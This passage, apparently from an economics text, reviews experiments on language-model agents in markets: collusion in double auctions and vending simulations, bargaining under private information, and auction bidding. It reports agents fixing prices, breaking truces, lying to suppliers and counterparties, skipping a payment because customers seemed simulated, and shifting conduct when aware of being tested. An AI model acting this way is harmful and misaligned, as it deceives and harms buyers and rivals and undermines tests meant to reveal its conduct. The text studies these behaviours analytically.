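Talking can also weaken a price agreement, because sellers who can always negotiate a new truce have little reason to keep the old one. The price stays at $5 only because both cafés threaten to charge $4 permanently if either cheats. But each would earn a dollar an hour less at $4 than at $5, so after a betrayal both would want to return to $5. Suppose they always agree to do so after one hour at $4. A café that cheats then gains a dollar now and loses a dollar in the next hour only if there is a next hour, so cheating is profitable on average.

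With a known last hour, backward induction rules out any promise to charge $5, unless the owners have a small doubt about each other.

### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers post the prices they will pay (bids), sellers post the prices they will accept (asks), and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Stock exchanges work this way.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each lot of metal costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent can trade one lot an hour for 30 hours. A program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks and sets the price halfway between them, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 lead to a trade at $93.

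Every trade creates a gain of $20, so in theory all five pairs should trade every hour, which makes 150 trades in a session. The theory predicts only a range for the price, because at any price between $80 and $100 five sellers want to sell and five buyers want to buy. A sixth seller would push the price down towards $80, and a sixth buyer would push it up towards $100, but with equal numbers competition doesn't determine where in the range the price falls. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price and anything higher as supracompetitive. A price of $92 therefore counts as a sign of collusion, although it clears the market as well as $90 does.

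### Messages between the auction sellers

In the basic version, each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour, which arrived an hour later. Agrawal and colleagues didn't suggest in the prompt that sellers use the messages to fix prices. They ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1.

When the sellers could message each other, they kept their asks above $90 on average, and the asks grew more alike over the session. Without messages, asks were no longer above $90 after the first ten hours. A second model's ratings of the sellers' private reasoning also showed more attempts to coordinate when the sellers could talk.

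The table also covers three versions with extra instructions, explained below. The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average markup.

| | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages, warning about monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
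| Messages, pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Messages raised the average trade price by about $3. The 95% confidence intervals for the average price with and without messages overlap, so the evidence for this result is weaker than for the result on asks.

The sellers seem to have gained nothing from exchanging messages. Their profit was lower with messages, though it varied so much between sessions that the difference could be chance. They held out for prices that most buyers refused, and an hour without a sale can't be made up later. If each seller had sold one lot every hour at $83, the five would have earned $450 in total, almost exactly what they made at an average price above $90. The buyers did worse too, with an estimated total gain of about $410, compared with $980 when the sellers couldn't talk. Theory predicts that a cartel will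 take money from buyers, but here the larger effect was that much of the metal went unsold.

This market is also a mild test of whether sellers keep their word. If all five buyers are willing to pay $98, all five sellers make a sale. A seller who undercuts the others only gets a lower price, because he can't sell a second lot, so he has no reason to break the agreement even in the last hour. He does have a reason when some buyers refuse to pay $98, because the lowest asks are matched first. Buyers did refuse in most of these hours, so a seller with a lower ask could probably have sold more.

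Prices depended somewhat on the model. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average in a second set of sessions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which were more willing to compromise with buyers, traded at $88.63.

The instructions mattered more. In one version, a message from the company's CEO threatened to decommission the agent if it didn't keep healthy margins, and said management was tracking the average price of its completed trades. The sellers then traded at about $96, but rarely. This is sensible for an agent trying to keep its average price high, since a sale at $85 brings in profit but lowers the average. In another version, sellers were warned that the exchange was monitoring messages, and prices fell to about $86. That version also limited the sellers' messages to five characters once the monitor had found clear collusion, so the shorter messages may also have contributed to the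 lower prices.

### Truces between vending machines

Sellers have much more freedom in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, which extends the single-agent shop simulation by putting several agents at the same location, each with its own vending machine. The agents can email one another, trade goods and make any deals they like, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. The models behaved quite differently in three sets of games from 2026.

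| Reported in | Sellers | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 initiated all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| August | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined one in every game |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models had (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

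In one game, Fable 5 considered offering a rival a price-fixing agreement because both were losing money to "penny wars", in which sellers keep undercutting each other by a cent. It also planned to make another competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. In theory, this works better than a promise because a supplier can punish a price cut by withholding goods.

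Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also ran other business simulations. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But Andon Labs found that the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

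Fable 5 started cartels in the Arena but finished behind both rivals, including GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to collude. We would expect this if the cartels held, since a seller outside an agreement can price just below the others and take their customers. Fable 5 may also have run its business worse, as it did in the single-agent test, where it made less than the older Opus 4.7.

### Opus 5 and the broken truces

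In the August games, the sellers made agreements and then broke them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol proposing a minimum price and soon selling below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), citing Andon Labs' findings, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its games, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors. It also suggested dividing up the products.

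The count of 11 doesn't show that Opus 5 was less reliable than its rivals. A seller that agrees to more truces can break more of them, and TechRepublic doesn't report how many each model made.

It is also unclear whether breaking truces was profitable. Both trade publications report $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in these games, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as its balance from the single-agent test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke far fewer truces, won the Arena.

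For the September models, Andon Labs published both sets of balances:

| | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Each model made less in the Arena, but we can't attribute the whole difference to price competition. The three machines together took in far more than any one machine did alone, so the location must have had more customers.

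### Whether theory predicts the betrayals

In theory, a profit-seeking seller should break an unenforceable promise when doing so is profitable, and several of these models did. The theory also explains why they made promises so freely, since making a promise doesn't reduce a seller's profit. It explains less well why rivals acted on those promises. If everybody knows that the promises are worthless, nobody should raise a price because of one, and so breaking one should gain nothing.

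The scoring may have made betrayal more attractive than it would be for an ordinary shop. TechRepublic describes the agents' goal as making more money than the other models. A page titled *Andon Labs*, which summarises Anthropic's account of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. A seller that cares about its rank has little use for a cartel that raises everybody's profit. If both cafés keep to $5, neither gets ahead. If one cuts to $4, it earns $10 while the other earns $6, and it keeps that $4 lead even if they charge the same price ever after. With two sellers and this goal, a promise to charge $5 should fail however long the game lasts. (With three, two of them might still gain by working together against the third.)

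The agents also knew when the game would end, because the prompt gave them a year. By strict backward induction, no truce should hold on any day. But over a year, even a small doubt about a rival can sustain a truce. If two sellers with vending machines set prices daily, and had the same profits and 10% doubt as the cafés, the high price could last for about the first eight months by the formula of Kreps and colleagues. Sellers who reasoned this way would keep their truces for months and break them late in the year.

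GPT-5.6 Sol quickly broke its own price floor, which doesn't fit that pattern but is consistent with a seller that wants to be ahead of its rivals or looks only at the next few days. Knowing when each truce broke would help distinguish these explanations, especially if Andon Labs also ran games with no announced end and with a prompt that rewarded profit instead of rank.

Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. This is harder to explain by incentives, because a selfish seller has no reason to refuse a deal it could accept and then break. General honesty doesn't explain it either, because Opus 5.5 lied to its suppliers. More likely, its training gave it a fairly specific aversion to price-fixing that Opus 5 lacked or overrode.

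### Sellers that know they are in a simulation

Some of these agents identified their setting as a simulation with nothing at stake. Fable 5 at first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game it reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs thinks awareness of the simulation often helped Fable 5 justify its conduct. In another case, the agent reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

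Even with that awareness, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect more than acts that do the most harm.

A later version, Fable 5.2, had even more information. 新智元 reports that in the single-agent test it recalled from the benchmark's published paper that each product had a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales. An agent with that information could calculate what a price floor would earn, which a real shopkeeper would have to learn from sales.

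An agent that treats the simulated year as a game can still try to win it, so awareness of the simulation matters less for testing the prediction that sellers break unenforceable promises than for predicting what the same model would do in a real shop. An agent might fix prices only because it believes its customers are imaginary, or refuse to only because it suspects that its ethics are being tested. Opus 5.5's refusals could come from such a suspicion or from a lasting rule. Comparing games in which its reasoning mentions a test with games in which it doesn't could help distinguish these explanations, though an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

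## Bargaining between a buyer and a seller

Most of the buyers described so far could only accept or refuse a posted price. When language models haggle instead, they are much closer to theory in whether they make a deal whenever one is worthwhile than in how they divide its value.

### What there is to divide

A buyer's reservation price is the most she will pay, and a seller's is the least he will accept. In the key-cutting example, hers is $9 and his is $2. The $7 difference is the gains from trade. Individual rationality means never accepting a deal that is worse than no deal, so the buyer would violate it by paying $9.50, and the cutter by selling for $1.

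Any price between $2 and $9 leaves both the buyer and the seller better off. To pick one, the mathematician John Nash listed conditions that a reasonable split should meet, for example that two people in identical positions gain equally and that they leave no gains unused. Only the split that maximises the product of the two gains meets all of his conditions. Here that product is (9 − p)(p − 2), which is highest at $5.50, where each side gains $3.50. When both sides care only about money, the Nash split is always halfway between the reservation prices, so a better outside option lowers the price a buyer pays. If borrowing the neighbour's key were worth $3 to her instead of $1, she would pay at most $7, and the Nash price would fall to $4.50.

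Nash's solution doesn't model the haggling itself. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled it as a game in which the seller names a price and the buyer either accepts it or names her own price in the next round. They alternate until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the seller's gain by δₛ and the buyer's gain by δᵦ. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1 and are higher for more patient bargainers.

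Whoever makes an offer only has to give the other side as much as it could get by waiting a round and making its own offer. Let x be the seller's share of the gains when he makes the offer, and y the buyer's share when she does. Then 1 − x = δᵦy and 1 − y = δₛx, which gives

x = (1 − δᵦ) ÷ (1 − δᵦδₛ).

Suppose the buyer is locked out in the rain, so δᵦ is 0.4, while the cutter's δₛ is 0.9. If he makes the first offer, he gets 0.6 ÷ 0.64, or 94%, of the $7 in gains, at a price of about $8.56. She accepts because waiting a round would get her 16% of the gains, which is worth 6% to her now, no more than he is offering. If both had a discount factor of 0.9, he would get 53% and the price would be $5.68. When the two are equally patient, the price approaches Nash's $5.50 as their patience increases.

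### When neither side knows the other's limit

Both theories assume the two sides know each other's reservation prices. Suppose instead that the cutter knows only that a customer is equally likely to pay up to $3 or up to $9, and that he can name just one price. Charging $3 earns him $1 for certain, while charging $9 earns him $7 half the time, or $3.50 on average. He therefore charges $9 and loses every customer who would pay only $3, even though each of those sales would have produced a $1 gain.

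More rounds of haggling could save some of those sales, but they would give the $9 customers a reason to hold out for the lower price. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if each side knows only its own limit and neither can be sure that a deal is possible, any procedure that both sides join voluntarily and that nobody subsidises will miss some worthwhile trades.

If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, even the best procedure produces a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $5. This misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains. Theory therefore predicts some missed deals when limits are private.

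### An early test

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over a single item. When each agent knew only its own price limit, they traded about 92% of the time, at an average price close to the midpoint between their limits.

In another set of negotiations, the agents knew each other's limits, so Rubinstein's formula applied. It implies that the seller's share depends only on the two sides' patience. When Deng and colleagues varied the seller's cost, the seller's share stayed roughly constant. The seller also gained from making the first offer, as predicted. When the prompt described an agent as busy and keen to close quickly, that agent got a worse price.

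This is weaker support for the formula than it may seem, because the researchers inferred the agents' discount factors from the prices instead of assigning them. An agent that always settled for 60% of the gains out of habit would also have produced a constant share. The effect of the busy prompt is better evidence, but only for the direction of the prediction. The agents also tended to violate individual rationality by compromising on their minimum price, until Deng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly that this minimum was absolute.

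### Negotiating a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave newer agents explicit discount factors and a harder problem. A shop buys stock from a manufacturer, which spends $30 on each unit, and resells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units. The shop knows which, but the manufacturer considers both equally likely. The two agents have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and if they fail, both earn nothing. Ordering the average demand is best, and creates an expected gain of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

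A shop with high demand wants the manufacturer to believe that demand is low so that it can pay less. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side responds best to the other and draws correct conclusions from the other's offers. If the manufacturer makes the first offer, it proposes a contract that only a high-demand shop would accept, and a low-demand shop counters in the second round. If the shop makes the first offer, that offer reveals its demand and the manufacturer accepts. In this equilibrium, agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

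Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. The prompts contained all the numbers except the shop's private information, along with an instruction to reject any contract that would lose money, but didn't explain the equilibrium strategy. The table covers the 2,160 negotiations in the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself. The fourth column gives the share of the possible gains that the contracts realised, and the fifth gives the share left after discounting for delay.

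| | Deals reached | Average rounds | Gains realised | Gains after delay | Contracts that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |

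The agents found nearly all the gains from trade, but they took more than twice as many rounds as they should have. One reason is that manufacturers who made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, halfway between the best orders for the two types of shop, instead of a contract designed for the high-demand shop. That offer suits neither type, so the agents then had to haggle to reach a better quantity.

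How much this delay matters depends on how realistic the discount factors are. A round between two language models takes seconds, so a real firm is unlikely to lose a third of a contract's value by waiting for two more. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. When they removed discounting from the prompt, bargaining took 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4, so the agents had responded to the loss from delay, but not enough.

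A high deal rate also includes some bad deals, because a contract that loses money for one side still counts as an agreement. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without a reasoning mode, made such contracts in 36% and 20% of their negotiations, respectively. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has a reasoning mode and made them in only 3%.

Shops accepted losing contracts more often than manufacturers (5.1% compared with 1.4%). The manufacturer only has to multiply the quantity by $30, while the shop has to allow for stock it may not sell. For example, a low-demand shop that pays $2,200 for 40 units would make $200 if it sold them all. But demand sometimes falls short of 40, so its expected revenue is only about $2,160 and it loses about $40 on average. Most losing contracts came from errors about revenue, so the weaker models seem to have failed more at calculating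 than at bargaining.

### How the models divided the gains

The more patient side received a larger share of the gains, as theory predicts, but the effect of patience was much smaller than predicted. When the shop was the impatient side, with a discount factor of 0.4 against the manufacturer's 0.9, theory predicted that it would receive about 13% of the gains, but it received 40%. When the manufacturer was the impatient side, the predicted share for the shop was about 91%, but it received 71%. All nine models divided the gains more evenly than theory predicts.

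Making the first offer barely mattered. Shops got 54.1% of the gains when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they didn't, while Rubinstein's formula gives the first mover an advantage of five to nine percentage points at these levels of patience.

Patience accounts for about 14% of the variation in the shops' shares. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation to it, but the four factors in their calculation (patience, demand, who opens and the model's tier) together explain only 15% of the total. The calculation leaves out which company made the model, and that had a large effect. When models bargained with their own copies, the buyer received 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

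Rubinstein's formula has no term for bargaining skill, so a stronger model should do no better than a weaker one would with the same patience. The next table shows the buyer's share when OpenAI's flagship and mid-tier models bargained with each other.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model, GPT-5.2, got more in either role. The division was most even when GPT-5.2 bought from GPT-5-mini, because its greater strength as a buyer roughly cancelled the advantage that sellers had when these models bargained with their own copies. As a seller, GPT-5.2 conceded less to GPT-5-mini than to its own copy, and it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did in the same role.

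A model's strength predicted its bargaining results less well when flagship models from different companies met. Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max did reasonably well as a buyer but kept only 27% as a seller, although two copies of it bargaining with each other realized nearly all the available gains. Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its cost and wait for the other side, while Gemini opened by claiming more than 80% of the gains.

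A firm that delegates its bargaining can also announce a level of patience different from its own. In Rubinstein's formula, a bargainer known to be more patient always gets a larger share. For sellers with a true discount factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most when their prompt announced a higher one, 0.9. But for buyers with a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better when the prompt announced less patience, contrary to the formula. This may be partly because they reached deals faster. Each combination had only 15 negotiations, so some of these gains could be luck.

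### Knowing the other side's limit

Information should be an advantage in bargaining. If a seller knows the most a buyer will pay, and the buyer doesn't know the least the seller will accept, then in theory the seller can hold out for a price close to the buyer's maximum and take most of the gains from trade.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with ten groceries and household goods. For a kilogram of rice, they drew the seller's limit at random between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it was drawn from. There were 80 negotiations per model in each condition.

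The table shows the buyer's average share of the gains. The Nash split is 50%.

| | Both limits known | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Neither knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

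With full information, every model came close to the Nash split. When only one side knew both limits, the uninformed side got more than half, the opposite of the prediction. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed agents made concessions when uninformed agents opened with extreme prices.

For example, suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.50 and the buyer's is $2.50, so the Nash price is $2.00. A seller who knows both limits may consider $2.10 a reasonable opening price. The buyer knows only that his limit could be as low as $1.20, so she opens there. If they settle at the midpoint, the price is $1.65 and she gets 85% of the gains. The seller should have refused to move so far, since he knew she could pay much more.

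The informed agents didn't concede out of honesty. A language model, GPT-5.2, rated how truthful they were about their own limits, on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. (GPT-5.2 was also one of the models it was judging, so a human check of the ratings would be useful.)

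In theory, buyers should ignore such claims. These buyers trusted them slightly too much, but the informed sellers still didn't get a larger share than the buyers did.

Agents reached deals at least 97.5% of the time in every condition, but this was an easy test of whether they find the gains from trade. For each product, the ranges of the buyer's and seller's limits meet without overlapping, so a deal was always possible. A rice buyer and seller who agreed on $2.10 would never lose money, whatever their limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result doesn't apply in such a case.

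### Hard bargaining

It does apply in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), because a third of the negotiations had no price that both sides could accept. Each of five models bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. This appears to be the Yale University study that Newsroom America reported in December in *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The models tested are well behind the current ones.

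The seller posted an opening price, and the agents then had up to ten rounds to bargain. The table covers the 400 listings for which a deal was worthwhile. Each share is an average over the deals a model made with all five opponents.

| | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
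| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

The agents again found most of the worthwhile deals, and a few misses are to be expected when buyer and seller keep their price limits private. But sellers took 63% of the gains on average, while the Nash split would give them 50%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller's opening price, from which the haggling starts.

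The main finding is that o3 didn't lose any deals by bargaining hard. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then cut its remaining markup by about 55% each round, so a seller with a limit of $100 would ask for $304, then $192, $141 and $119. Buyers who accepted early paid high prices, and those who held out still got a deal. Lowering the price gradually would be pointless in Rubinstein's game, because the buyer accepts the first offer. When the seller doesn't know what the buyer will pay, it is a sensible way to find out.

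Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the smallest share and the fewest deals. Five models are too few to show that conceding faster caused this. The prompt also advised every agent to open aggressively and concede gradually, so the ranking partly measures how well each model followed that advice.

Pressure from o3 also caused some sellers to violate individual rationality by selling at a loss. In the 200 negotiations per pairing where no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Averaged over all five buyers, their rates were about 2%. When o3 sold to a copy of itself, it never sold at a loss.

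MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes in an international competition between AI negotiators. This doesn't contradict the results for o3, because an agent can write friendly messages and still open high.

Newer models still differ mainly in how they divide the gains. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tested 18 models as buyers for a simulated business, every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. Their shares of the bargaining range varied from 60% for Kimi K2.6 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7. The deal rate slightly overstates their success because it leaves out the 11% of negotiations that a model opened during the year and never returned to.

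Agents don't make deals with everyone, though. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 never exceeded its budget and reached a deal in only 6.6% of its negotiations with a seller prompted to be strictly unyielding. If the seller's price was above the budget, walking away was correct. If it wasn't, GPT-5.4 gave up a small gain by holding out for a better price.

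### Bargaining over real goods

In these simulations, the experimenter assigns every reservation price, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used things people actually owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee was then represented by a Claude agent that had a $100 budget and posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without further human input. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees exchanged the goods.

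All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that led to no exchange of goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents, both as sellers and as buyers. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same person for $38. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

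The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices set by people who gave those instructions. The stronger model's advantage is consistent with the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, but both comparisons are between models from the same company. They don't show that a stronger model would get better prices when bargaining with another company's model, as Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller illustrates.

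Project Deal gives less evidence on whether the agents found the gains from trade. Most of the listed items went unsold, but we can't tell how many should have sold without knowing what each was worth to everybody else. An agent can also respect its price limit and still make a pointless deal, as when one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. The employees also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about what the employees wanted.

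## Testing explanations for the departures from theory

When no rule restrained it, a selfish GPT-5.1 seller charged 7 for the big treatment, although a careful buyer would refuse to pay even 4. Mistakes like this have at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent fails to work out the game | Help with the reasoning, or a more capable model, removes the error |
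| It cares about something besides its own profit | A different objective removes the error |
| It distrusts the other side | The error disappears when the other side's behaviour doesn't matter |
| It copies what people do or write | It makes the same errors as people |
| It reacts to how the experimenter presents the choice | Rewording the same rules changes its decision |

The objective prompts already provide some evidence on whether sellers depart from theory because they have a different goal. These prompts largely determined whether GPT-5.1 sellers cheated, but sellers told to care only about their own payoff didn't charge the prices that a selfish seller should. A different goal therefore explains the honesty of sellers given the fairness prompt better than it explains the prices of the selfish ones.

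The other explanations are hard to tell apart in a market for expert services, because the right price depends on what buyers expect and the right purchase depends on what sellers will do. Some auctions avoid this problem.

### An auction where beliefs don't matter

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $30 to one bidder. The table shows what she earns from three possible bids.

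| Highest rival bid | She bids $25 | She bids $30 | She bids $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $28 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| $33 | $0 | $0 | −$3 |
| $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bidding $30 is never worse than bidding another amount, because her bid determines only whether she wins, while her rivals' bids determine the price she pays. Bidding $25 instead changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30, in which case she misses a profitable purchase. Bidding $35 changes it only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35, in which case she overpays.

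Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy here, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid whatever the rivals do. A bidder's beliefs about her rivals therefore can't explain a departure from it. Risk aversion can't explain one either, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) point out in *Engineering Simplicity*, because the argument holds for anyone who prefers more money to less.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder who values the item at $30 would earn nothing by bidding $30. She has to bid less, by an amount that depends on how her rivals bid. Suppose she has two rivals, whose values are equally likely to be anything up to $49, and each bids two thirds of his value. Her chance of beating both is proportional to the square of her bid b, so her expected profit is proportional to (30 − b)b². This is highest at $20, two thirds of her value. Bidding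 two thirds of their values is therefore an equilibrium for all three. But if she expected her rivals to bid $5 below their values, her best bid would be about $18.33. A bid that differs from the equilibrium in this auction may therefore reflect only a different belief about how rivals will bid.

### How models bid

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (earlier titled *Learning from Synthetic Labs*), Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in both kinds of auction. Three copies of the same model bid against one another, each with a value drawn at random from $0 to $49. Each bidder could bid once and was instructed to maximise its expected profit.

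The table shows the average distance between the bids and the theoretical prediction, as a percentage of the average predicted bid. The figures for people are estimates, because Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct human bids from the summary statistics of older experiments.

| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 10% |
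| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini weren't simply copying how people behave in auction experiments. Like people, they found the first-price auction harder, but only Claude shared people's tendency to overbid in the second-price auction. In one older experiment, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below it. Of the bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low.

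The agents may have been copying common advice. Zhu and colleagues asked them for a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. That is sensible in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid, but GPT-4o did it whatever the payment rule. On average it bid 82% of its value in first-price auctions, above the theoretical 67%, and 88% in second-price auctions, below the theoretical 100%. It also bid 88% in third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid and a bidder with two rivals should bid twice her value.

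Small errors in a second-price auction cost very little. If the bidder with a value of $30 bids $27 against two truthful rivals, her expected profit falls by about 10 cents, from $3.75. An agent would get little feedback from a loss that small, which may be one reason why Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when bidders saw the results of earlier auctions. The expert-services sellers' mistakes cost much more, because their prices could leave them with no buyers.

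### Supplying a way to reason

If bidders fail because they can't work out the game, the right hint should help. Zhu and colleagues tested 20 changes to the prompt with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The table shows how six of them affected the average distance between the bid and the bidder's value. The starting figures differ slightly because the comparison groups differ.

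| What the added text did | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Described what happens if the bidder wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explained that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Stated that all bidders are rational and all know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Told the bidder to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asked what the other players would do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
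| Told the bidder to dislike risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two results support the idea that these models failed to work out the game, since neither hint changed the bidder's goal. But both hints nearly state the key step of the argument, so they do more than encourage thought. The general request to consider the worst case had almost no effect.

Asking about the other players made the bids worse, although their behaviour doesn't affect the best bid. A model can therefore take the other side's behaviour into account even when it has no reason to. If GPT-5.1 buyers do the same, some of what looks like distrust of sellers could be a reasoning error.

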